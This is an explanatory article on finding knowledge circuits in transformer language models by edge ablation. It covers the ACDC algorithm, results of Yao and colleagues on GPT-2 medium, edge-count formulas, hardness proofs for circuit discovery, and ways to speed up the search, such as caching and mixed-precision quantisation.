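# The cost of edge-by-edge ablation when mapping knowledge circuits in transformer language models

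## What a knowledge circuit is and how ablation finds it

A knowledge circuit is a small set of connections inside a language model that is enough on its own for the model to recall a fact or a type of fact, such as the official languages of countries. Finding such circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by tracing their internal computations. The direct way to find a circuit is ablation, which means switching off one connection, running the model again, and checking whether the right answer has become less likely. The search is slow because every test needs a new run, and even a model that is small by present standards has tens of thousands of connections. Researchers have since devised faster methods, several of which estimate the effect of an ablation without carrying it out.

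The idea grew out of an older question about where a model stores facts. Modern language models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) sort earlier research on memory in transformers into two hypotheses, one that places knowledge in the MLPs and one that gives attention the larger role. Most of that research examined the parts in isolation. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the connections between the parts and introduced the term "knowledge circuit".

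### The transformer as a graph

A transformer predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a vector, the input embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by one MLP. A head carries information between positions in the text. It gives a weight to each token so far and "attends to" those with the most weight, adding a transformed mixture of mainly their vectors to the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

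Heads and MLPs add to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their method of analysing transformers on this property in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it equals the input embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The heads within a layer are additive too. The usual formula stacks their outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but splitting that matrix into blocks turns the product into exactly a sum of separate contributions, one per head.

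Write I for the input embedding, A(l, j) for head j in layer l, and M(l) for the MLP in layer l. Then:

input to a head in layer l = I + the sum of all A(l′, j) and M(l′) in earlier layers l′ < l

input to the MLP in layer l = the same sum + all heads A(l, j) of layer l itself

Since each input is a sum, an analyst can isolate any term in it. For example, a head in layer 7 contributes a definite vector to the input of a head in layer 14, even though six layers lie between them. Each such contribution is an edge. These edges make the model a directed graph whose nodes are the input embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output. Every node has an edge to every later node, except that heads in the same layer do not feed each other. GPT-2 medium, the model that Yao and colleagues studied most closely, has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Its graph has 410 nodes and about 81,000 edges. A circuit is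 a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them.

The additive picture is a simplification. Before a component uses its input, a step called layer normalisation rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on every term in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, keep the additive picture by treating the rescaling as approximately fixed for a given input.

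The analyst also has to choose how finely to divide the model. Heads and MLPs are the common choice, but one could instead separate each head's query, key and value inputs, treat each neuron as a node, or use a separate node for each position in the text. Yao and colleagues used one node per head and one per MLP, and they acknowledge that this is coarse. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, which may not all have the same function.

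### Switching off a component or an edge

Ablating a node replaces its output with some other value everywhere that output goes, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one receiving component. If the edge runs from head x to MLP y, y receives its usual sum with x's term swapped out, and every other component still receives x's real output. Barez and colleagues call edge ablation path patching. It can separate two routes that start at the same head, which ablating the whole head cannot do.

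Researchers have used three replacement values. Zero ablation deletes the term. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, which removes whatever is specific to the current prompt. Activation patching, in the sense used here, substitutes the value that the same component produced on a different prompt. It needs a clean prompt, which is the one under study, and a corrupted prompt, which resembles the clean one but lacks the information the analyst wants to trace. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) pairs "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". It requires the two names to have the same semantic type, number of tokens and positions in the prompt.

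The choice between zero ablation and patching affects which connections the search can find. Both prompts in that pair ask for a mother tongue, so a component that only signals that the answer is a language gives much the same output on each, and patching it changes little. Zero ablation removes the component's whole output, including that signal. Its circuit can therefore include connections that carry information about the relation, while a circuit found by patching with this kind of pair will tend to include connections that carry information about the person.

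Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to ablate with values from another prompt. They cite the argument that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it could be in, so a later component may fail because its input is strange rather than because it lacks the information. But in their own experiments on two tiny transformers whose algorithm was known in advance, their search did poorly with values from another prompt and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

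Testing one edge takes a forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output, whatever the replacement value. Ablation does not use the backward pass, which runs from output back to input and computes gradients, the sensitivity of the result to each internal value. Several of the faster methods depend on the backward pass.

A finished circuit must be tested for faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Researchers usually measure this by ablating everything outside the circuit at once and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a faithful circuit must also be necessary, meaning that removing it should impair the behaviour. They add that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the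 variance in the behaviour.

### The procedure of Yao and colleagues

Yao and colleagues represent a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, for instance (France, official language, French). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, "The official language of France is", and the model should continue with the object. They give each edge e the score

S(e) = log p(object | full model) − log p(object | model without edge e)

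and delete the edge if S(e) falls below a threshold. They used zero ablation and tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, to suit different kinds of knowledge. If removing an edge lowers the object's probability by a factor of e^(−S), then at a threshold of 0.01 the edge survives only if its loss costs the right answer about 1 per cent of its probability. Too high a threshold leaves the circuit incomplete, and too low a one fills it with connections that do nothing useful.

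The order of the tests comes from ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues whose code Yao and colleagues adapted. The search starts with the whole graph and goes through the nodes from output to input. At each node, it removes one incoming edge at a time, runs the model, and either restores the edge or leaves it out permanently. ecosyste.ms' *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, a copy of the instructions for the code, includes a sample run for capital cities on GPT-2 medium with zero ablation, a threshold of 0.01 and 20 example facts. A circuit can therefore represent a relation as well as a single fact.

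ACDC compares each candidate removal with the graph left by earlier removals, so small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, it would remove a hundred edges whose removal each caused a loss of 0.009, and together these removals would cut the object's probability by about 60 per cent.

Removing an edge that suppresses the right answer makes that answer more likely, so S(e) is negative and the search deletes the edge, however strong its effect. Conmy and colleagues had already noticed that searches which optimise a single metric miss "negative" components, parts of the model that harm performance on the task. Yao and colleagues measure only the probability of the right object, whereas Conmy and colleagues' default metric compares the whole output distribution before and after a removal. Even with that metric, they recovered negative components only at very small thresholds.

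### How well the circuits recalled facts

For each of 14 relations, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from validation facts that GPT-2 medium, with one partial exception, already got right. They then ran the circuit by itself on those facts and on a separate set of test facts. Their measure was Hit@10, the share of facts for which the correct object is among the ten most probable tokens. On the validation facts the circuits averaged 0.73, against 0.98 for the full model. On the test facts they averaged 0.47 against 0.44. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every relation. The work took one to two days per relation. Five of the relations show the spread:

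| Relation | Edges in circuit | Validation, full model | Validation, circuit | Test, full model | Test, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

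The validation result is good evidence that the search found something real. On average, the 14 circuits kept about three quarters of the model's score, though even the largest has only 573 edges. That is under 1 per cent of the graph by a plain count of edges, although Yao and colleagues describe their circuits as less than 10 per cent. Validation is still the easier of the two tests, because the search had used the same facts to decide which edges to keep. The random circuits are also a weak control, because a model that has lost 99 per cent of its connections at random would hardly be expected to produce sensible text, let alone the right language.

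The circuit and the full model have similar averages on the test facts, but their scores differ on nine of the fourteen relations. The circuit scored higher on five and lower on four. One of the five ties, capital cities, tells us nothing about the circuit because both scored zero. On the country's language, the circuit scored 0.75 and the full model only 0.16. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components had been hindering the full model. A related but more mundane explanation is that the search uses a signed score, so it deletes every edge that works against the right object and tends to produce a circuit that is better at the task than the full model. Such a circuit may be interesting in itself, but it does not reproduce the model's behaviour.

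Hit@10 is also a loose measure. A circuit that kept the relation but lost the country could still fill its top ten with common languages, and for many countries one of those would be right. A stricter measure, such as whether the right object ranks first, would distinguish this circuit from one that kept both.

The fruit colour circuit clearly failed. It got 0.13 of the test facts right, while the full model got 0.93, so the search had removed something the model was using. Size does not explain the failure, because this circuit has more than four times as many edges as the one for native languages, which kept 0.76. One possible cause is that small losses added up. The circuit for names and religions, with 423 edges, also lost half its validation score. The average of 0.73 covers results from 0.20 to 1.00, so anyone using this method should check the figure for a relation before treating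 its circuit as a map of how the model recalls that relation.

### What the edges add: the official language of France

Yao and colleagues traced one circuit in detail, the one that completes "The official language of France is" with "French" in GPT-2 medium. To see what each component contributes, they passed its output through the model's own output step, which shows the tokens that the component makes more likely. (In their notation L14H7 is head 7 of layer 14, and MLP17 is the MLP of layer 17; the count starts from zero.)

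At the last position of the prompt, "French" climbs the ranking gradually through the early and middle layers and reaches first place after MLP17. Later layers only raise its probability further. A study that ranked layers by importance might report only that layer 17 matters for this fact, and perhaps layer 14. The circuit's edges explain why these layers matter by showing that three heads feed MLP17, namely L14H13, L14H7 and L15H0.

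L14H13 is what Yao and colleagues call a relation head. It attends to the word in the prompt that expresses the relation, and its output favours tokens such as "language" and "Language". L14H7 is a mover head, which attends to the subject, "France", and carries information from there to the last position. MLP17 combines the results of both heads. L14H7 also has an edge directly to the output, so the answer gets there both through MLP17 and around it. A list of important layers would not reveal the direct route.

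Ablating the heads supports this division of roles. Removing the mover head from the circuit made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so the output was still a language, but the link to France had weakened. Removing the relation head made filler words such as "a" and "that" more likely. Yao and colleagues also describe mix heads, which attend to both the subject and the relation and mostly behave like mover heads.

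The main input to L14H7 comes from L7H14, another relation head, whose output includes the names of languages such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues hypothesize that L7H14 acts as a signal that switches the mover head on. This also deserves some caution because layer 7 is in the first third of the model. They concede that reading a component through the output step can mislead in early layers, whose vectors may not yet be in the form that the output step requires. L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies, which fits the idea that some heads serve a family of related questions.

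Researchers disagree about what exactly a mover head moves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how GPT-2 small recalls a country's capital in two steps. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, pass the country's name to the last position as an "argument", and the model then applies a function that turns the country into its capital. Consistent with this, the country's name becomes noticeable at the last position in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it in layer 10.

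Yao and colleagues did not see that pattern. In their example, the probability of "France" at the last position stays near zero in every layer, and the output of L14H7 already contains "French". They conclude that the head extracts the answer from the subject's position, where earlier layers have put it. The direct edge from L14H7 to the output fits their reading, because a head that delivered only the country's name would contribute little to the answer through an edge that bypasses the later MLPs. The two accounts concern different models and relations, but they overlap, since the work on GPT-2 small also found that an attention head applies part of the function.

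Such a map can also help explain an error. Given "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 medium answers "Malaysian". Yao and colleagues found that both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up in the residual stream before layer 15, and that the mover head L15H10 then selected the wrong one. Distinguishing this failure to transfer the right answer from a failure to recall it requires knowing what each component passes to which others.

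A fact may have more than one circuit. Hochman and colleagues studied two larger models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using whole layers instead of edges. They looked for a minimal path, which is a set of layers that can process the subject well enough for the model to answer correctly, and from which no layer can be dropped. They let the representation of "Angela Merkel" pass only through the chosen layers and filled the layers in between with values from the prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The resulting paths often skipped layers, and most facts had at least one alternative set that also sufficed, usually deeper and longer than the path the model normally uses.

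A search that deletes edges one at a time may keep one such route and discard another that would have worked equally well. Which route it keeps can depend on the order in which it tests the edges, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where a different order changed their result.

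## Why testing every edge takes so long

ACDC needs roughly one forward pass for every edge it tests, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of attention heads. A larger model therefore needs many more passes, and each pass takes longer. The passes must also run one after another, because the result of each test determines which graph the next one starts from. Better hardware and software can shorten the search, but no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

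### The algorithm step by step

Conmy and colleagues begin with two runs of the unmodified model. A run on the corrupted prompts supplies the replacement values, which the program stores for every component. A run on the clean prompts gives the full model's probability for each possible next token. Call the full graph G and the current circuit C. The search then goes as follows:

1. Set C equal to G.
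2. Sort the nodes from output to input.
3. Take the next node v in that order, and an edge w → v that enters it.
4. Remove that edge from C for the moment and run the model on the clean prompts. Every edge missing from the graph, including this one, carries its stored corrupted value.
5. Measure how much further the predictions have moved from those of the full model. If the increase is below the threshold τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
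6. Do the same for the other edges into v, then move to the next node. After the last node, C is the circuit.

The measure in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

D(G‖C) = Σ p_G(t) · log [p_G(t) / p_C(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and p_G and p_C are the probabilities from the full model and from the circuit. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and it becomes large when the circuit gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the full model. The program averages it over the prompts and removes the edge if

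D(G‖C without w → v) − D(G‖C) < τ

Yao and colleagues kept this loop but used their own score S(e) and zero ablation.

Working backwards from the output allows a shortcut. If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can reach the output. Removing its incoming edges would not change the divergence, so the program can delete them without running the model. The algorithm published by Conmy and colleagues visits every node, but the manual practice it automates follows only the surviving edges back to their sources. Skipping these edges would also explain why their running times depended so much on the size of the circuit they found. They ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with 50 prompts that share one pattern and test indirect object identification, a standard task for circuit methods. In the standard example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives some milk to someone, and the model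 should complete the sentence with "John". One run took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and kept nine of the model's 144 heads. Larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

The tests have to run one at a time because each depends on C, which depends on every earlier result. Suppose two heads pass on the same information about France. If the program tests each head's connection against the full model, both connections look dispensable, because the other is still there. Running both tests at once and acting on the results would delete both connections and lose the information. ACDC removes the first connection, then finds that the second is now essential and keeps it.

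This order of work limits how much a second GPU can help. The program can batch all the prompts for one test, and a laboratory can run searches for different relations on different machines, but neither shortens the chain of tests within one search.

ACDC also automates only one of the three steps that Conmy and colleagues describe in the search for a circuit. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. The researcher then chooses the granularity, such as whole heads or single neurons. The third step, which ACDC automates, is to patch activations until only the necessary connections remain. A person still has to work out what each surviving component does. Researchers usually go through the three steps several times, with slightly different prompts or a different granularity, and have to run the search again each time. This trial and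 error is impractical when each search takes two days.

### Counting the edges

The previous section's figure of about 81,000 edges for GPT-2 medium is based on one input per attention head. But a head uses its input in three ways, to compute a query, a key, and a value. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it carries over from them. An edge can matter for one of these but not the others, so most circuit software gives each head three separate inputs, which nearly triples the number of edges.

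Take a model with L layers of H heads, and number the layers from zero. Before layer l there are 1 + (H + 1)l components, namely the input embedding plus H heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. Every one of these sends an edge to each of the 3H head inputs in layer l and to the layer's MLP. The MLP also receives an edge from each of the H heads in its own layer. The output receives one from all 1 + (H + 1)L components. Adding these up over all layers gives

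E = (3H + 1)[L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2] + HL + (H + 1)L + 1

For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, this is 37 × 870 + 144 + 156 + 1 = 32,491. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, a study of circuits for single prompts, report exactly this number. Their counts for three larger models also match the formula:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges, one input per head | Edges, separate query, key and value | Count in Wu and Barez |
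|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 11,611 | 32,491 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 80,965 | 231,877 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 132,249 | 386,713 | 386,713 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 280,063 | 810,703 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, and 7B models of the same shape | 32 | 32 | 543,281 | 1,592,881 | 1,592,881 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 766,225 | 2,235,025 | 2,235,025 |

Conmy and colleagues give a slightly higher figure for GPT-2 small, 32,923. The difference of 432 is three edges per head, probably because their code also counts the links between a head and its own query, key and value. The same difference explains their totals for two small models without MLPs, so it is worth checking for when comparing published counts.

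For models of this size, the formula gives about 1.5·H²·L² edges, or one and a half times the square of the total number of heads, HL. The number of parameters does not directly affect the result. GPT-2 XL has more edges than Llama-3-8B because it has 1,200 heads compared with 1,024, even though it has 1.5 billion parameters compared with 8 billion.

Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer multiplies the number of edges by about 16. If every head keeps its size, each pass also needs about eight times the arithmetic, because there are twice as many layers and the model's vectors double in length, which gives each layer four times as many parameters. A full search therefore needs roughly 128 times the arithmetic. The time may grow more slowly at first, because a small model leaves much of a modern GPU idle.

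### Measured running times

Yao and colleagues needed about one to two days for each type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium, on an Nvidia A800 GPU, and call the approach "time-intensive". Wu and Barez timed ACDC on GPT-2 large with an A100. It took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, to find the circuit for one prompt of the "John and Mary" kind. Gradient-based methods took under ten seconds for the same job. Dividing each time by the number of edges in the graph gives the following averages:

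| Search | Model | Edges in graph | Time | Seconds per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues, one task, 50 prompts | GPT-2 small, one input per head | 11,611 | 8 minutes | 0.04 |
| Yao and colleagues, one relation | GPT-2 medium | 231,877 | 1–2 days | 0.37–0.75 |
| Wu and Barez, one prompt | GPT-2 large | 810,703 | 5 hours | 0.02 |

The row for Yao and colleagues is based on separate query, key and value inputs for each head. Their paper describes a graph with one input per head, but they adapted a library by Conmy and colleagues, who note that it now supports only separate inputs. With one input per head, the average would be between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds.

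The largest of the three models has the lowest time per edge, so these figures clearly do not measure the speed of a single pass. One reason is that the number of prompts differs. Wu and Barez ran one prompt, while the sample command in the code of Yao and colleagues uses 20 facts. A GPU processes prompts more efficiently in a batch than separately, but 20 prompts still take longer than one.

Skipped nodes probably matter more. Wu and Barez count two passes per edge, one with the edge corrupted and one without. If their program had run both passes for all 810,703 edges, each pass would have taken 11 milliseconds. That is very fast for a 36-layer model in ordinary research software, so the program probably deleted a large share of the edges untested. A program can also avoid the second pass by storing the current circuit's divergence, which it already measured at the last removal it accepted.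 Yao and colleagues tried three thresholds, and if their one to two days cover all three searches, the time per edge falls to a third of the figure in the table.

Hardware explains little of the difference here because the A800 is very similar to the A100, although different hardware can easily change a running time several times over. The rest of the difference may come from the software. The seconds per edge reported in one study are a poor guide to the running time of another unless the prompts, the threshold and the treatment of skipped nodes are similar.

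With that warning, the figures give a rough range for a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, if the GPU, the prompts and the share of skipped edges stay the same. Wu and Barez's five hours become about ten hours if a pass takes no longer than in GPT-2 large, and nearly four days if the time per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a whole relation, Yao and colleagues' one to two days become one to two weeks on the first assumption and between four and nine months on the second. The actual times probably fall between these estimates, since the smaller models do not use the whole GPU. Even one to two weeks per relation is too long for anyone who expects to run the search more than a few times.

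### What makes the total larger

A study usually needs many searches. Yao and colleagues drew on a dataset of 47 relations, and their main table covers 14 of them. At one to two days each, all 47 would take one GPU between seven weeks and three months.

Each threshold a researcher tries requires a separate search. The result of a search at τ = 0.02 cannot be cut down or extended to give the circuit for τ = 0.01, because the two searches may make different decisions about an early edge and test different graphs from then on. The search with the lowest threshold tends to be the slowest, because it keeps more nodes and so can skip fewer edges. A method that gives every edge a fixed score avoids repeated searches, because the researcher can rank the edges once and cut the list at any point.

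More prompts make each test slower once the batch is large enough to fill the GPU. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used 600 prompts for each circuit, thirty times as many as in the sample command for knowledge circuits. This was practical because the paper mainly used a gradient-based method.

Their results also suggest that one circuit per task may not be enough. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested, for 136 pairs of variants, whether each variant's circuit worked on the other. Both circuits did in only 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. None of the four tasks was factual recall, but Rai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models recall facts through more than one mechanism too.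 If so, a relation such as "official language" might need a separate search for each group of facts or each way of phrasing the question.

Giving each token position its own node makes the number of edges grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt. "The official language of France is" has six tokens, so GPT-2 medium would go from 231,877 edges to about 1.4 million. Conmy and colleagues left positions out of most of their experiments to save time. In one case, this meant their graph could not separate two jobs that earlier researchers had found a single head doing at different positions. For another task, on gendered pronouns, they compromised by giving five important tokens their own nodes and grouping the rest.

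Testing takes far longer if each MLP is split into neurons. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, so the edges between neurons in different layers alone number about 4.6 billion. At 0.37 seconds per edge, testing them would take more than fifty years. Many researchers prefer to use features, which are patterns of activity identified by a separately trained network. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are usually even more numerous. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on individual neurons, but only in tiny transformers built to carry out a known algorithm.

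### Why edge ablation needs so much memory

In an ordinary forward pass, all heads in a layer read the same vector from the residual stream, so the GPU stores it once. Ablating an edge changes the input of only one component. After many removals, every component has its own list of missing edges and needs its own version of the input. With 32 heads per layer and three inputs per head, each layer needs 96 versions of the vector instead of one.

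The program must also store every component's output separately, whereas an ordinary pass adds each output to the residual stream and then discards it. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 1,057 components that send edges, each with an output of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, these outputs take about 8.7 megabytes for each token position, and the corrupted values need a second store of the same size. For 20 factual prompts of ten tokens, each store needs about 1.7 gigabytes, which is manageable. The batch that Conmy and colleagues used for one of their tasks, 40 passages of 300 tokens, would need over 100 gigabytes for each store.

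Removing edges does not make the model faster either, because each removed edge still needs a replacement value and the program still has to run every component that remains connected. Conmy and colleagues say that their techniques generally slow the forward pass down. If a program rebuilds every input from its parts, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1.6 million edges needs about 6.5 billion extra additions per token position. An ordinary pass needs about 7 billion multiplications, so rebuilding the inputs can take nearly as much computation as running the model itself.

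### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

The cost described so far is the time for one sweep through the edges. ACDC is a greedy search that makes the locally best choice at each edge and never revisits it, so a different set of removals might have led to a smaller circuit. The obvious way to be sure of finding the smallest circuit is to test every possible subgraph, but for GPT-2 small the number of subgraphs has 9,781 digits.

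Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this. They studied networks made only of multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a node. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. Their basic question was whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size.

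They proved that this question is NP-complete for a single known input. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no fast method is known. ("Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network.) The version that uses activation patching is also NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is even harder, because even checking an answer may be slow.

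The problem stays hard even in networks with few layers. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help much, because under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so an analyst who has found one circuit for a fact has no general way to learn how many others exist.

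These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs apply most directly to searches among the neurons of a transformer's MLPs, and do not cover a graph of whole heads or a test that tolerates small differences in the output. It is reasonable to infer from their work that an ordinary ACDC search is hard, but this has not been proved.

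Adolfi and colleagues also identified a kind of circuit that can be found quickly. A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and contains at least one known component whose removal breaks it, though the rest may be unnecessary. To find one, a program can put the components in any order and use binary search to locate a point where adding a single component turns a failing circuit into a working one. In a graph with 231,877 edges, this takes about 18 tests. The result may still contain most of the model, so the guarantee is of little use by itself. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC gives useful results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this also explains why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts.

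Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a search that removes one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. In their example, the inputs are two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₂. The network combines its components by exclusive or, so two equal values cancel. One circuit has three components, one that supplies x₂ and two that both supply x₁. It gives the right answer because the copies of x₁ cancel. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a single component that gives the right answer. A search that tries only single removals therefore stops at three components. The same could happen in a language model if one head adds something to the residual stream and a later head removes it.

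One sweep would be enough if faithfulness were monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that, in that case, a greedy search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. Language models do not seem to behave this way under the usual tests. In an early version of ACDC that maximised the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, Conmy and colleagues saw this preference vary between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run. Wu and Barez found that a common faithfulness score swung widely as they added edges to circuits for exam questions.

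It takes little computation to get a weaker guarantee, that every remaining edge is necessary given the others. The program repeats the sweep until it can remove nothing more. Hadad and colleagues put the worst case at the square of the number of components, which would be over 50 billion tests for GPT-2 medium, but in practice the second sweep only has to cover the edges that survived the first. The largest circuit in the main table of Yao and colleagues has 573 edges, so another sweep would take minutes. When it repeats sweeps, the program should test the total divergence from the full model, because small losses could add up under ACDC's rule.

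Stronger guarantees take much longer to compute, at least with present tools. Hadad and colleagues also used software that proves a circuit stays close to the full network for every input within a small region, whereas ordinary methods test only a sample. On small image classifiers for handwritten digits, the same greedy search took about 0.3 seconds per circuit with sampling and ten minutes with proofs. For colour photographs, it took about 0.2 seconds with sampling and 50 minutes with proofs. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, and the sampled ones often failed when the input changed a little. These networks are far smaller than GPT-2 small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs are not yet feasible for state-of-the-art models.

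## Making each ablation cheaper, or testing fewer edges

Search time is the number of tests multiplied by the time per test. A researcher can reduce either and still test by ablation. Some savings need only a different setting or better bookkeeping. Others rely on lower numerical precision or a quick first stage that rules out much of the model.

### Savings that need no new method

Using a coarser graph saves the most time. Giving each head one input instead of three reduces the number of edges in GPT-2 medium from 231,877 to 80,965. Treating all the heads in a layer as one component would leave 50 components and 1,225 edges, which would take 8 to 15 minutes to test at the average speed of Yao and colleagues' search.

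With one input per head, a surviving edge no longer shows whether it affects where the head attends or what the head carries over from there. Merging whole layers loses more detail. In the circuit for the official language of France, it would combine the mover head L14H7 with the relation head L14H13. One could search the coarse graph first and then split only the layers that survive, but two heads in one layer may push the answer in opposite directions, which makes the layer look unimportant.

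Using fewer prompts shortens each test but does not reduce the number of tests. Removing more prompts stops helping once the batch is too small to fill the GPU, and Wu and Barez still needed five hours for a single prompt on GPT-2 large. A circuit based on one fact may also include edges that matter only for that fact, and may lack edges that matter for most other facts of the same type.

Caching means storing a result instead of computing it again. Conmy and colleagues already cache the corrupted run, and caching the clean run too would save more computation without reducing accuracy. ACDC works from output to input, so when it tests the edges into layer 14, it has not yet removed any edge into layers 0 to 13. Those layers still produce the same outputs as in the clean run, so the program can store these outputs once and start each test at layer 14.

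Most edges enter late layers, because late components have more predecessors. If each test started at the layer its edge enters, it would run only about 35 per cent of the layers, averaged over all the edges in GPT-2 medium, and the search would be nearly three times as fast. This would need little extra memory, since edge ablation already requires the separate output of every component. Conmy and colleagues mention storing only the corrupted run, so their published times probably do not include this saving.

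A program can also test several edges in one batch, with a different edge missing from each copy of the prompts. Each test starts from the same circuit, so the program may delete two edges that can substitute for each other, which ACDC's strict order prevents. To catch this, the program can run the circuit again without any of the rejected edges, and repeat the tests one at a time if the predictions have changed too much. Batching helps most with small models, which leave much of the GPU idle.

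### Lower precision everywhere except the head under test

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shortens each test by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. The name stands for "per attention head quantization", and quantisation means storing numbers in fewer bits. This saves memory, and recent GPUs also calculate faster with shorter numbers. However, rounding the whole model from 32 bits to 8 ruins the search.

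The reason lies in how computers store fractions. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a mantissa that holds the significant digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. The 8-bit format that Wang and colleagues use has only three bits for the mantissa and four for the exponent. This causes two problems:

- **Underflow.** Very small numbers become zero. Wang and colleagues put the smallest step of the format at 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. On that figure, an edge with an effect of 0.005 would appear to have no effect, and ACDC would delete it even at a threshold of 0.001. (The format also has some less precise numbers down to about 0.002, so the problem may be smaller than this suggests.)
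- **Lost mantissa bits.** A small number can vanish when the program adds it to a large one. Between 8 and 16, the format contains only whole numbers, so 8 + 0.4 comes out as 8. The residual stream is a long sum, and a change in one small term can disappear in the same way.

PAHQ avoids most of this damage because ACDC compares two runs that differ in one edge. Rounding errors in the rest of the model affect both runs similarly and should largely cancel out, but an error in the output of the component under test directly changes the measured difference. Wang and colleagues therefore use 32 bits for the head where the tested edge starts, 8 bits for all other heads, and 16 bits for the remaining parts, including the MLPs.

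A GPU cannot mix precisions within one matrix multiplication, so the program calculates the head under test separately:

1. Before the search, it puts 8-bit weights for every head on the GPU and keeps the 32-bit weights in the computer's main memory.
2. For each test, it starts copying the 32-bit weights of the head under test to the GPU.
3. During the copying, the GPU computes the queries, keys and values of all heads in that layer at 8 bits.
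4. When the weights arrive, the GPU computes the queries, keys and values of the head under test at 32 bits and substitutes them for the 8-bit versions.
5. The program converts the other heads' results to 32 bits and completes the attention step.

The next edge to test is known in advance, so the program can load the next head's weights while the current test is still running. Copying and computing at the same time takes only as long as the slower of the two. This overlap accounts for nearly all of the gain in speed. The search took about 20 minutes with it and 94 minutes without it, because the GPU kept waiting for weights. Ordinary ACDC took 99 minutes.

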